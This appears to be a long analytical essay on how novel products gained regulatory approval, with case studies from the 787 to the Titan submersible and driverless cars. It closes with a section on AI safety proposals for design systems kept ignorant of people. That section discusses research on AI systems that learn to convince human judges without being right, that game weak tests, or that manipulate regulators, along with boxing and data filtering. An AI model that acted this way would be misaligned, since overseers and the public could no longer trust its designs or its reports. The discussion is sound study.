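OceanGate therefore knew a good deal about regulators' practice, including what officials checked and where their authority was unclear. Applicants in the earlier cases used such knowledge to find out what evidence they had to produce, but OceanGate used it to avoid producing any. This knowledge gave OceanGate no information about whether the hull was strong enough.

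### How OceanGate built the hull

OceanGate built two full-size hulls. It retired the first after people on test dives in 2019 heard cracking and an employee found a crack. The director of engineering had refused to approve the hull for that summer's Titanic trips, and Rush fired him.

For the second hull, the company changed its materials and methods and tested two one-third-scale models. Neither reached the pressure at the Titanic's depth of about 3,800 metres. One imploded at a pressure equivalent to 2,800 metres, and staff stopped the other test at 2,500 metres because the model was about to fail.

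OceanGate blamed wrinkles in the carbon fibre, so it made the final hull from five one-inch layers, hardening each one before adding the next and bonding them with adhesive. According to the NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), the company never tested a model made this way. The finished hull passed a test at the pressure found at 4,200 metres, only 9 percent deeper than the wreck. For a vessel rated to 4,000 metres, the engineering society's final test would have required the pressure found at 6,000.

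The NTSB examined pieces trimmed from the ends of the hull and found wrinkles, pores and gaps in the adhesive. Many of the wrinkles had been ground flat, which removed carbon fibre. OceanGate had calculated an implosion depth of about 7,500 metres by assuming perfectly shaped layers and perfectly aligned fibres.

Boeing engineers studied a carbon-fibre hull for OceanGate in 2013 and concluded that it was feasible but needed more research, careful control of manufacturing, and scans for hidden defects. Their design was 7 inches thick and included diagonal fibres. OceanGate made its final hull 5 inches thick and left the diagonal fibres out.

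### The warning system and Dive 80

Rush relied on a monitoring system to make up for uncertainty about the hull. Eight acoustic sensors picked up sounds such as breaking fibres, and strain gauges measured how the hull deformed. A screen showed the pilot a green, yellow or red status. Rush said the system would give ample warning of a failure.

No test had established this. OceanGate based its interpretation of the sounds on hulls made by other methods, and a Boeing engineer testified that buckling would not necessarily set off an alert. The system ran only during dives and reset after each one, so it kept no running total of damage. The U.S. Coast Guard also found that three of the eight acoustic sensors were not working in 2022.

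The system nevertheless recorded serious damage. On 15 July 2022, as Titan neared the surface at the end of Dive 80, people inside it and in a nearby boat heard a loud bang. The working sensors registered a burst of sound, and some strain readings jumped. Rush decided that the submersible had shifted in its frame, and OceanGate kept diving.

The company's staff had plotted strain against time, which made dives hard to compare. The NTSB later plotted the same data against depth. Before the bang, strain had risen steadily with depth. Afterwards, some gauges showed a different pattern near the surface, which suggested that layers of the hull had separated.

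Separated layers buckle more easily than a single thick wall. As a rough guide, a wall's resistance to bending grows with the cube of its thickness. If the innermost of Titan's five layers came completely loose, the wall would keep about half of its original stiffness:

(1³ + 4³) / 5³ = 52%

The wreckage had separated in two places, between the first and second layers and between the third and fourth. If both separations were complete, only 14 percent would remain by the same calculation. The real loss before the implosion was probably smaller, because the layers may still have been partly attached, and investigators could not tell how far the second separation had spread.

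Titan reached the wreck twice more that month. It then spent the winter uncovered in a car park in Newfoundland, where any water in the hull could have frozen and expanded. In 2023, a ship towed it more than 2,900 nautical miles. Titan imploded on its first deep dive of that season. The NTSB attributes the implosion to local buckling, while the Coast Guard considers a glued joint near the front another possible starting point.

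### Warnings from staff and outsiders

OceanGate had many warnings before it built the second hull. In January 2018, David Lochridge, its director of marine operations, inspected the first one and raised safety concerns. He wanted the American Bureau of Shipping to certify the vessel and called scans for hidden flaws "critical", according to Outside. Rush fired him. Lochridge complained to the federal workplace safety agency, but the agency did not investigate promptly, which the Coast Guard considers a missed opportunity to intervene.

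That March, members of a Marine Technology Society committee drafted a letter to Rush expressing "unanimous concern". They warned that OceanGate's "experimental" approach could have catastrophic results and urged the company to follow a classification society's rules. The Marine Technology Society never formally sent the letter, but Rush received a draft and called the committee's chairman to complain.

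### What a review would have caught

A reviewer could have found most of the problems without a rule on carbon fibre. The existing hull rules are meant to ensure that a hull can withstand the pressure with a margin on every dive, and that inspectors can find damage before it becomes dangerous. A reviewer working from that purpose would have asked how strong the hull was as built, how many dives it could survive and how anyone would detect hidden damage. OceanGate had no good answer to any of these. The failed models would have been an obvious concern, and a surveyor at the factory could have seen the wrinkles.

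A reviewer would have been less certain to reject the monitoring system. The scale models had made loud noises before they failed, and the reviewer might have taken this as proof that the final hull would too. The FAA made a similar mistake when it accepted thin evidence about the 787's battery. Repeated pressure tests would have partly protected against this error, because they can reveal a weak hull even if nobody has predicted how it will fail.

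A review before the first Titanic trip could not have caught the damage from Dive 80. A later inspection might have, but only if inspectors could scan the hull. OceanGate's staff thought the wall was too thick to scan, though the Boeing engineer testified that Boeing had scanned carbon-fibre structures at least as thick. OceanGate was right that classification alone could not make its managers respond properly to a loud bang between inspections.

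A review would probably have kept this hull from ever entering service. OceanGate would have had to spend years on further testing or switch to a metal hull, and it might have run out of money before finishing either.

### Changes since the loss

In August 2025, the Coast Guard's investigators recommended that the agency update its 1993 guidance with the industry's help and set out a clear process for novel designs. They noted the industry's complaint that the 150-foot limit discouraged new operations and might encourage companies to ignore the rules. They also wanted the agency to stop giving submersibles research status. Finally, they proposed that any submersible an American company builds, owns or operates should have to meet a classification society's standards if it carries anyone besides its owner, whether the company calls its customers passengers or mission specialists.

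That October, the NTSB recommended that the Coast Guard commission an expert study and base new regulations on it. Both agencies also want the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations body for shipping, to make its voluntary guidelines on passenger submersibles mandatory.

Some changes have already taken effect. The US workplace safety agency now sends mariners' whistleblower complaints to Coast Guard investigators. In April 2026, Transport Canada published a bulletin on passenger submersibles that added reporting requirements for dives, but the department cannot enforce its bulletins. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada has therefore recommended that the department make the international guidelines mandatory for any crewed submersible that is registered in Canada, operates in Canadian waters or uses a Canadian support ship. Titan was unregistered and the Titanic wreck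 lies outside Canadian waters, so only the condition about support ships would have covered Titan's final dive.

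## What the approvals required designers to know

OceanGate knew a lot about the limits of officials' authority but made little use of what engineers knew about hulls. The designers of the other five products needed to know something about both officials and hazards. The table compares what each project required designers to know, under the headings text, purpose, accepted evidence and regulator's practice, and where they could find it. The last column separates effects on the product from effects on paperwork and timing.

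| Design | Text | Purpose | Accepted evidence | Practice | What the knowledge changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 787 | Published airliner rules, with gaps where aluminium had made a rule unnecessary | Match the protection that aluminium gave, and prevent battery runaway. Found in physics, accident records and the FAA's published reasons | Boeing and the FAA agreed on it privately | How far FAA staff would rely on Boeing's expertise. Visible mostly from inside | Purpose changed the fuel-tank system. Weak evidence let a flawed battery through. Practice changed little in the design |
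| Joby air taxi | Published airplane and helicopter rules, then criteria for this aircraft | Let the pilot reach a safe landing place after losing power. Published with the criteria | Joby and the FAA settle it in issue papers | Which certification route the FAA would choose. Known, at best, to people with good contacts | Purpose shaped most requirements. Practice changed timing, pilot licensing and a few requirements |
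| Ascent timber tower | State building code, with an 85-foot limit | Keep the building standing until people are out and firefighters have finished. Published by the national code committee | Fire tests. The team learned in meetings which ones the city wanted | Whether the commissioner and fire department would support timber. Learned in meetings | Purpose and evidence led to thicker columns and a second water supply. Practice decided whether the project went ahead |
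| KJ Muldoon's gene editing | Published rules on investigational drugs | Avoid unreasonable risk and, before any sale, separate the drug's effect from other influences. Published in regulations | Tests in cells, mice and monkeys before treatment. Draft guidance covers approval for sale | How flexible the FDA would be. Visible mainly in its decisions | Evidence shaped the testing more than the drug. Practice affected timing |
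| Reactors not cooled by water | Published criteria for water-cooled reactors | Limit the release of radioactive material. The 2018 guide gives reasons for each criterion | A repeatable accident analysis. Partly in endorsed methods, partly in the staff's written questions | Whether the NRC would accept a reactor without a leak-tight building. Nobody could know until 2018 | Purpose changed the design criteria. Practice changed paperwork and delayed a basic choice about the building |
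| Titan submersible | Coast Guard rules and a published engineering standard | Keep a margin of strength on every dive and make damage detectable. An engineer could infer this from the hull rules | Pressure tests listed in the engineering standard | What officials checked and where their authority ended. Learned from local offices | OceanGate set purpose and evidence aside. Practice changed where it sailed and what it called its customers |

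The text of the rules was public in all six cases, but knowing it was never enough to get approval. The purpose of the rules had the most influence on the products, while regulators' practice mainly affected how long approval took and what the company had to file.

### What the cases have in common

Regulators and applicants adapted the old rules in much the same way each time. They asked what harm a rule prevented, then looked for something that would prevent the same harm in the new design. The FAA required a controlled emergency landing instead of gliding or autorotation, and the NRC accepted any reliable means of stopping the chain reaction, not just control rods. The FDA listed other ways to rule out chance and wishful thinking when a randomised trial is impossible.

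Designers could read the purposes of most requirements in published documents, and an engineer could usually work out the rest from physics and accident history, as with the aluminium wing. But a requirement's purpose seldom determines its exact figure. Safety aims alone did not settle the 270-foot limit for timber towers, Joby's 17-knot wind figure or the failure targets for air taxis, on which Europe and the FAA differed. A stricter failure target can mean more backup equipment, so an agency's choice of target can affect the design as well as the schedule.

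Regulators tend to turn terms negotiated with one company into general rules or guidance, so a second applicant can usually look up much of what the first had to negotiate. The FAA published its standard air taxi criteria 16 months after it finished Joby's. The NRC's 2018 guide cites the view the agency had sent NuScale in a letter two years earlier, and the FDA issued draft guidance on individualised treatments about a year after KJ's first infusion. Timber is a partial exception, because the national rules and Ascent's approval took shape in parallel. The process can also be slow. Seven years after the 787's wing-fire condition, the FAA was still repeating it as a special condition for the Airbus A350 instead of amending its general rules.

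Titan is an exception to this pattern. Its evidence requirements were perhaps the clearest of the six, because OceanGate could have looked them up in a published standard, while Joby had to spend years negotiating its own. Titan produced no agreed terms for a later designer to use, and it was accident investigators who proposed new rules.

### Where the cases differ

How much influence one official has depends partly on who has the authority to approve. One city commissioner could have stopped Ascent, whereas the FAA had to defend its plans for Joby's aircraft in public. But personnel changes can matter at national agencies too, as they probably did when the FDA reversed its position on uniQure.

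The number of people at risk affects what a regulator asks for. The FDA could weigh the risk for one sick baby, whereas the FAA has to set terms for thousands of healthy air taxi passengers.

Some purposes are much easier to find than others. The FDA's reason for requiring controlled trials is written in a regulation, but no rule mentioned how long a wing should resist fire. Agency contacts may help little with an unwritten purpose, because the officials may not have noticed it either.

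Policies also differ in how predictably they change. The model building code changes on a fixed schedule, unlike the FAA's certification route for air taxis. A company facing an unsettled policy can spend more to design for the strictest likely outcome, or delay the project until the policy is settled.

### A biased sample

These six cases are mostly American, and each left a large public record because the design was famous for its novelty. US agencies have to publish reasons for their rules, so these cases probably make a rule's purpose look easier to find than it would be in many other countries.

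The public record also covers arguments about hazards better than it covers doubts and disputes inside an agency. The FAA's dispute over air taxis is public largely because government auditors investigated it. Much of the record on the 787's battery and Titan comes from accident investigators, whose job is to look for missed hazards. Designers who gave up after a discouraging first meeting, as Ascent's team could have, left little or no record. The table therefore probably understates how much practice matters.

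### Who is the driver of a driverless car?

The purpose of a fire-resistant wall is easy to state without mentioning people's thoughts or actions. This is harder for US car safety standards, because the people who wrote them assumed that a human would be driving.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes these standards but doesn't approve cars in advance. Each manufacturer certifies that its cars meet the standards in force when it builds them, and NHTSA may test them afterwards. In November 2015, Google asked the agency how the standards applied to a car without a steering wheel or pedals. Google didn't want to add them because it feared that passengers would override the software and make the car less safe.

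Federal regulations define a driver by position, as the person sitting directly behind the steering controls. Nobody in Google's car would fit that description, so Google suggested three readings:

- Rules that mention a driver do not apply to the car.
- The software is the driver.
- The left front seat is the driver's seat, even if the person in it can't drive.

In its February 2016 reply, NHTSA (2016) identified the software as the driver, reasoning that the driver is "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving". The agency still had to decide how software could meet each standard.

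The brake standard requires brakes to be "activated by means of a foot control". NHTSA accepted that software might be able to stop the car safely, but said that an interpretation could not override the plain wording. In June 2026, it proposed new wording, described in *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*. Cars that only software can drive would no longer need a hand or foot control, but would have to stop within the same distances. The rule's purpose still makes sense without a human driver, and the pedal was only one way to achieve it.

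A turn signal must cancel itself when the steering wheel rotates. Google's car had no steering wheel, so it would use the position of the steering rack, the part that the wheel moves in an ordinary car. NHTSA agreed that this worked "as NHTSA would have intended, had vehicles without steering wheels been available" when it wrote the standard. An engineer could have reached the same conclusion about past officials' intent by asking what the mechanism does, because a signal that keeps flashing after a turn misleads other road users, whatever part was supposed to switch it off. Google's design still fell short, because the standard also requires a "manually operated control" for cancelling the signal. *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reports on a plan to remove unnecessary manual controls.

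Mirrors and wipers help a person see, but their more general purpose is to ensure that whatever drives the car knows what is around it. In 2016, NHTSA agreed that the software could receive the view that mirrors give a driver. But the existing test relied on the position of the driver's eyes, and NHTSA had no test for whether the sensors provided enough information. In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) proposed to exempt cars without manual controls from its wiper and defroster standards, since nobody inside needs a clear view to drive. It kept the purpose of those standards by adding that failing to keep the sensors clear could be a safety defect, but it didn't supply a test for this.

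One rule refers to the driver only to specify a location. Manufacturers must put a label about tyres on the "driver's side" of the car. NHTSA told Google to use the left side, as is customary, and has since proposed new wording, according to the National Law Review (2026).

Vehicle standards mostly cover equipment, and they lack a test for sensors because of another unstated assumption, that a licensed human driver would notice a child in the road. Without a human driver, somebody has to write a test of driving. NHTSA plans a rule on the skills that driving software must demonstrate in tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable", according to the federal regulatory agenda published by the Office of Management and Budget. In July 2026, NHTSA also announced a three-year, $5 million consortium to speed up work on such standards.

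The standards' purposes did not by themselves determine the new wording. In research that began in 2017, NHTSA examined 81 standards to find "safety-neutral technical translations" for cars with no human driver. The first proposed amendments were simpler than those in the research reports. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Crash Avoidance Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* suggests that the agency may have wanted to finish quickly.

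### Zoox asked and Tesla did not

NHTSA advised Google in 2016 that it could ask for exemptions while the agency worked on the rules. In August 2025, the robotaxi company Zoox applied for an exemption from parts of eight standards, arguing that its car was at least as safe overall as one that met them all. It submitted nine appendices and later answered further questions, according to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026). On 31 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) granted the exemption for two years, with operating conditions that it can update as the technology matures. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year.

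Tesla certified, without applying for approval, that its Cybercab met every applicable standard, although the car has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. It put the car into commercial service in Austin on 3 September, and NHTSA opened an audit that day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) lists the audit's questions, including how far Tesla relied on a judgment that some standards did not apply. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, expects that judgment to be the core of Tesla's defence. The argument resembles the first reading that Google suggested, which NHTSA did not adopt.

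A week after opening the audit, the agency ordered Tesla to answer 21 requests under oath. Tesla has replied, but the public version is one sentence declaring the whole file confidential (Rivers, 2026, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*), so outsiders can't judge Tesla's argument yet.

The Axios article *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) says Tesla bet that it needed no permission because the Trump administration was dropping the rules in its way. If that is right, Tesla's forecast of what officials would do affected the car's design more directly than such forecasts did in any of the six main cases.

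Even if the forecast is correct, the first Cybercabs may not benefit, because they have to meet the standards that applied when Tesla built them. The changes to the brake, wiper and label rules were apparently still proposals in November 2026. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* says that individual exemptions may become unnecessary once the agency finishes updating its standards. It also describes a rule that allows exemptions to cover vehicles built earlier, but a company would still have to ask for one.

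### Facts about users and facts about officials

Car standards still serve people when a car has no driver. In 2016, NHTSA asked how a car should protect its passengers when software starts it moving. People outside the car may also need to know that nobody is watching the road, so NHTSA has proposed optional cyan lights to alert them (Potter, *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode*).

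Evacuation rules depend even more on human bodies and behaviour. The FAA requires the manufacturer of an airliner with more than 44 passenger seats to show that everyone can get out within 90 seconds, using no more than half the emergency exits. In a live test, at least 35 percent of the passengers must be over 50, and some must carry dolls that represent infants. An engineer designing the cabin needs to know how fast people of different ages move and whether they hesitate at the top of a slide.

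Rules on pilot workload are similar. An airliner's manufacturer has to consider how much work each crew member must do to fly, navigate, communicate and monitor the aircraft's systems. Like that manufacturer, Joby can't rely on exceptional pilots, so it needs to know what ordinary ones can do.

A designer can learn these facts about users from experiments, accident records and medical research, and the facts don't change when an agency gets a new head. But a designer can't learn by studying passengers whether the FAA will accept a computer simulation instead of a live evacuation, because that depends on the agency's officials.

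Some rules have purposes that involve people's states of mind. The FDA wants a drug trial to separate the drug's effect from the hopes of patients and doctors, so the trial's designer has to understand how hope affects what people report. But a designer can usually state a rule's purpose without referring to the state of mind of the official who applies it.

The same person can be both a user and an official. Milwaukee's firefighters would work inside Ascent during a fire, and the project also needed their department's support. The design team could treat the firefighters' concerns about stairwells as information about how crews fight fires or as a condition of the department's support, but either way it had to design stairwells in which firefighters could work.

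## Proposals for technical AI that knows nothing about people

Some AI safety researchers want to build systems that are very good at science and engineering but know little or nothing about people. Such a *restricted design system* might invent a better battery or a stronger hull without learning how engineers, customers or officials think. Its builders could check its work more easily and would have less reason to fear that it was manipulating them.

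Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, asked their field to put more effort into AI that works without "human models", meaning learned models of what people want, approve of or do. They did not propose a particular system. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, outlined one called STEM AI. Its developers would train it purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would inspect its internal workings to make sure that it "isn't thinking about anything outside of its sandbox".

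### Why leave people out

The main worry is manipulation. To mislead its supervisors, a system would need to predict which mistakes they make, which loopholes they overlook and how they respond to what it tells them. Kumar and Garrabrant wrote that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space". A system that can predict how its supervisors will react to a report needs only a small change to write reports that produce a particular reaction.

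They also worried about ordinary programming errors. If a mistake made a system pursue some goal without limit, it would be better for that goal to concern abstract puzzles than human welfare, because a single wrong sign in a program about human welfare could make the system work against people. They thought the very worst outcomes depend on information about humans that a restricted system would not have.

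A system that knows nothing about people could also be easier to monitor. A general assistant has to think about its users, so an inspector who finds such thoughts must work out whether they are honest or manipulative. In a system meant only for physics, any sign of reasoning about human psychology would be a warning. Hubinger adds that a system that models an agent, such as a person, is more likely to become an agent itself and pursue its own goals. Kumar and Garrabrant mention a similar risk but expect the effect to be small.

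### What an approval is worth

Kumar and Garrabrant's most developed argument concerns independent checking. In their example, an AI system designs a mass transit network. People first test the system on made-up cities, where it produces reasonable-looking designs with supporting arguments and measurements. A design that looks good probably is good if the system knows a lot about transit and nothing about people, but if it also knows what people find convincing, the design may look good for that reason instead.

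The same argument applies when the judge is a regulator. As an invented example, suppose an examiner approves 90 percent of sound aircraft designs. The examiner misses 10 percent of the flawed designs if they come from a system that knows only engineering, but 60 percent if they come from a system that has learned what reassures this examiner, because those designs come with the right kinds of charts and test results.

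| What the system knows | Sound designs out of 100 | Sound designs approved | Flawed designs approved | Share of approved designs that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering only | 50 | 45 | 5 | 90% |
| Engineering and the examiner | 50 | 45 | 30 | 60% |
| Engineering, the examiner and the users | 80 | 72 | 12 | 86% |

An approval is stronger evidence that a design is sound when sound designs are much more likely to pass than flawed ones. A sound design is 9 times as likely to pass as a flawed one in the first row (0.9 / 0.1), but only 1.5 times as likely in the second (0.9 / 0.6). The system in the second row therefore wins far more approvals, but each is weaker evidence to the public that the design is sound.

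In the last row, knowledge of people also makes the system a better designer, perhaps because it can account for how passengers behave in an evacuation. The public gets 72 sound designs instead of 45, and 12 flawed ones instead of 5. That tradeoff might be good for seating layouts but terrible for reactors.

Regulators have some protection because much of their evidence comes from physical tests. Whether a battery catches fire in a test doesn't depend on what the design software knows about the FAA. But somebody still chooses the tests and describes the results. The FAA accepted Boeing's plan to leave out a short-circuit test partly because one nail test, run under mild conditions, had gone well. Nobody had to manipulate the FAA to get this result. A system that had studied what the agency accepts might find similar gaps in testing on purpose, or drift into them because its training rewarded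 approvals.

Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for an exam from past papers. A high mark then shows mainly that the student can pass exams, whereas the mark of a student who studied the subject reflects knowledge of it. For a design system, the record of past approvals is like a large collection of past papers.

Keeping knowledge of people out of the AI reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. If engineers reject every design that looks wrong and adjust the system until its designs look right, they may end up selecting designs that fool them. For example, if a flawed design has a 10 percent chance of passing each review and the company keeps resubmitting it with changes that leave the flaw in place, the chance that it passes at least one of five independent reviews is 41 percent (1 − 0.9⁵). Kumar and Garrabrant consider this selection pressure weaker than the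 pressure inside a system that models its judges, because people apply it only a few times, while training can apply it constantly.

### Learning to pass the test

Developers train most general AI models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and a model can earn a high rating by being right or by only seeming right. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues asked people to judge a model's answers to reading questions and programming problems, usually within three to ten minutes. Training on human feedback made the model better at convincing the judges but no better at the tasks, and the judges approved wrong answers more often. The result is weaker evidence about a review that lasts years, because the judges had little time. But officials can't examine every page of a long application with equal care either.

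A test without human judges can have the same weakness. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used a standard set of four-way multiple-choice questions to measure models' knowledge of dangerous biology. Random guessing scores 25 percent, but always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent. The researchers had to drop the questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone. They also trained models on deliberately false biology, and the scores often went up. They suspect that the false texts made the models better at exploiting cues in the test. None of this required knowledge of human psychology, so a system that knows nothing about people can still learn to exploit a weak test.

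### What the restriction costs

Supervisors can train a system by rewarding only its results, such as whether a simulated beam holds, or by also judging its reasoning. Judging the reasoning helps them catch a system that reaches correct answers by a dangerous method, but the system may also learn about the supervisors from their judgements. A design system meant to know nothing about people would therefore have to learn mostly from results, and its reasoning might become very hard for people to follow. This is the strongest objection to the idea, because keeping the system ignorant of people would weaken another safety measure, human oversight of its reasoning. Someone who expects oversight to work well will probably want more of it, so the proposal has more appeal for those who expect oversight to fail.

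The restriction may also fail as systems become more capable. A powerful system with goals of its own would have a reason to learn about the people who control its computers and electricity. Hubinger points out that even a system that considers only technical problems could create models that consider other things.

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that usefulness is a further difficulty. People leave many of their wishes out of any written specification. A system that understands people can often fill these in, but users of a restricted system would have to turn each task into a precise technical problem themselves. That would be hard for the transit network, because its purpose is to carry people, and even abstract puzzles reveal a little about whoever chose them.

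Hubinger is more optimistic about the economic value of purely technical AI, which he thinks could cure major illnesses and bring larger benefits than any other advanced AI. But a system that can't think about people can't help researchers align later systems with human wishes, and the technology it produces might make advanced AI easier to build without making it safer.

Other people regard technology as a naturally safe subject, like Go. A program can reach superhuman strength at Go by playing against itself, and nothing in the game describes the program's developers. The blog post *I’ve updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* extends this reasoning to other subjects. It relies on a condition from a researcher known as davidad that developers should use only training data that would be equally likely in a universe with different physics, where octopus-like minds had built the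 AI. If developers also block accidental channels, such as access to clocks and networks, then according to the post the system has no chance of learning virology from data that doesn't contain it.

Go meets the octopus condition, but most engineering doesn't. Designing a faster computer chip requires knowledge of what existing factories can make and what customers will use the chip for. Designing an airliner requires knowledge of the size of human bodies and the force of bird strikes, and the federal regulations mention both pilots and legal categories such as "passenger for hire". A system trained on data that met the condition might solve equations for a wing, but people would have to do much of the rest of the design. The post's certainty also depends on the assumption that a model can't infer something that isn't stated in its data, which experiments have challenged.

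### Keeping knowledge out of a model

A developer can try to remove knowledge from a finished model or keep the model from acquiring it. Removal has mostly failed because the methods usually suppress the knowledge without erasing it, and a few hundred steps of *fine-tuning* (further training on selected examples) can bring it back.

O'Brien and colleagues therefore filtered the data before training. They made a list of terms from 24,453 documents on potentially dangerous biology, and flagged any training document that contained at least two of these terms. In their strictest version, they deleted every flagged document, about 8 percent of the main training set. In another version, they used a small language model to check flagged documents from the final stage of training, and put the harmless ones back. Filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training.

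The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The filtered models did no better than chance on the dangerous biology when they had to assess each possible answer separately, and their general abilities did not noticeably suffer. They also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the forbidden material, more than ten times what models protected by earlier methods could withstand. This is still a modest barrier, since each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, though collecting the material may be harder for an attacker.

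Rathi and Radford (2026) later improved on this result in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, where they tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. They filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, because a document on another subject may contain a sentence about medicine. GPT-2 had similarly learned some French from scattered phrases in English documents.

Rathi and Radford measured success by how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to learn as much medicine as the filtered one. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, it would need less than 1/7,000 of what the filtered model had used. When whole documents were filtered, it would need about 1/30. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging for filtering larger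 models.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further by training a model on filtered data and, at intervals, training it to get worse at predicting medical text. To predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, their 1-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much medical fine-tuning as a model protected only by filtering. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) discusses a different approach, in which developers confine unwanted knowledge to particular parameters during training and then delete those parameters.

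These results show that developers can withhold a specialised subject, but they are much weaker evidence that developers can withhold knowledge of people. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, and fails for general tendencies such as writing abusive text, which don't depend on precise knowledge. Understanding what people want and how they persuade each other is probably closer to a general tendency. It appears in novels, news, emails, product reviews and a good deal of engineering writing, so a filter that removed all text containing it would leave very little.

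Removing a century of institutions from a model's training data still leaves plenty of human behaviour to learn from. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained only on text from before 1931. That text could not mention the FAA, which did not yet exist, but the paper reports that such models make "fascinating conversation partners". Even a cutoff date is hard to verify. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports a test of historical models on 2,344 events from before and after their cutoffs. The models generally kept to their dates, but a wrong answer doesn't prove that the training data was clean, because a model may fail to recall an event that was in its data.

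A system can also use information in its prompt that was left out of its training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, and their filtered models did well on them when given passages containing the answers. Another protective method, which disrupts a model's processing of the forbidden subject, prevented this, but no combination of defences held up when the models were both fine-tuned and given the passages. An engineer could therefore undo some of a restricted design system's ignorance just by pasting in an email from an official.

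### Working out what was left out

Filtering removes text about a subject, but the remaining documents may still contain hints about it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could combine such hints. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between well-known cities and five unnamed places, one of which was labelled "City 50337". They left out every known city within 2,000 kilometres of an unnamed place and slightly altered the distances, so that the model could not simply match them to memorised figures.

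Although no single training example revealed where City 50337 was, the model could often identify it as Paris, place it in France, and describe what people ate there, without writing out any reasoning. In other tests, models trained on individual coin flips could identify whether a coin was biased, and models trained on a function's inputs and outputs could write its definition.

The ability was unreliable. GPT-3.5 failed to learn some functions, though the larger GPT-4 did better on every task that both attempted. The Paris result also depended on geography that the model already knew. A system that had never learned about cities could have learned the distances but not named the place. A design system trained from the start without any knowledge of people might likewise lack the background to make sense of hints about them.

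In later experiments, models made similar inferences from stranger hints. According to *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), Betley and colleagues trained a model to give 19th-century names for birds, and it began to behave as if it lived in the 19th century more generally. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes experiments in which models were trained on other examples that agreed with reliable sources, and then absorbed more from those sources than from unreliable ones. With regulations, a model might similarly infer which authorities a designer has to take seriously from the repeated use of a standard across many documents.

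### What rule text reveals about a regulator

A restricted design system given the FAA's regulations and nothing else about the agency could still learn quite a lot. From the evacuation rule for airliners, it could infer that people move at different speeds and that the agency doesn't assume everything will work in a crash.

Such a system could learn about the FAA's attitude to risk by comparing documents. The target for catastrophic failures is stricter for airliners than for small airplanes, so the FAA evidently accepts more risk in smaller aircraft. The same wind requirement appears in the helicopter rules and in Joby's criteria, which suggests that the agency prefers to reuse figures it already trusts. The system could combine many such comparisons, much as GPT-3.5 combined distances, and make a fair guess at what the FAA would require of the next unusual aircraft.

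A technical AI that knew nothing about people could not infer everything about regulators from their rules, which record what an agency decided but contain few clues about who nearly decided otherwise. It could not learn from the small-airplane rules that FAA managers and staff were arguing over how to certify air taxis, or from Wisconsin's building code that Milwaukee's commissioner was a forester.

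The statements that agencies publish with their rules are the hardest documents to classify. They often contain the best account of a rule's purpose, as with the rule on flammable vapour in the 787's fuel tanks, but they also show how officials respond to objections, which companies complained, and when the agency changed its mind. Deleting them helps keep the system ignorant of people, but it also weakens the system's understanding of hazards.

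Filtering by token might keep the technical reasons and remove the arguments between people. None of these experiments tried that on regulations, where the two would be harder to separate than medicine and biology. For example, when the FAA said that the data did not justify a bird deterrent on Joby's aircraft, its statement was about both birds and how much evidence satisfies the FAA.

### General models in design offices and agencies

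The leading AI models of 2026 are general systems, trained on enormous amounts of text that very probably include a large part of the public regulatory record. Developers filter their data, but for narrower purposes than removing knowledge of people. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the removal of duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data, and promises filters for specific harms later. According to O'Brien and colleagues, developers who mentioned filtering had not, as of 2025, said precisely what they had removed or how well it had worked. Removing personal data such as home addresses also does not stop a model from learning how people think.

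Applicants and agencies have begun to use general models in approvals. In July 2025, Idaho National Laboratory and Microsoft announced a project that would use AI to draft the engineering and safety reports needed for nuclear permits and licences. In June 2025, the FDA introduced Elsa, an AI tool that it said was already helping staff review plans for clinical trials. In both cases, people remained responsible for the final documents and decisions.

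Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about independent checking applies to these tools even if nobody builds a restricted design system. Suppose the applicant's software and the regulator's software each miss 10 percent of serious flaws. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 percent of those flaws get past both. If the two tools rely on the same model and miss the same flaws, the figure stays at 10 percent. A regulator can reduce this risk by using a different model, or by having its own engineers examine the raw test data before they read the applicant's explanation of it.

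## Does novel design require a model of the regulator?

A company could avoid the danger of a persuasive design system by building one that knows nothing about officials. There would be little point if that system couldn't design anything worth having. The approvals of the 787, the air taxi and the other products suggest an argument that it couldn't:

1. Much of the value of a superhuman designer lies in designs that no existing code foresees.
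2. Such designs are of use only if a regulator approves them.
3. Approval depends on the purposes of older rules, the evidence the regulator accepts and the regulator's practice.
4. To reason about these things is to model the regulator.
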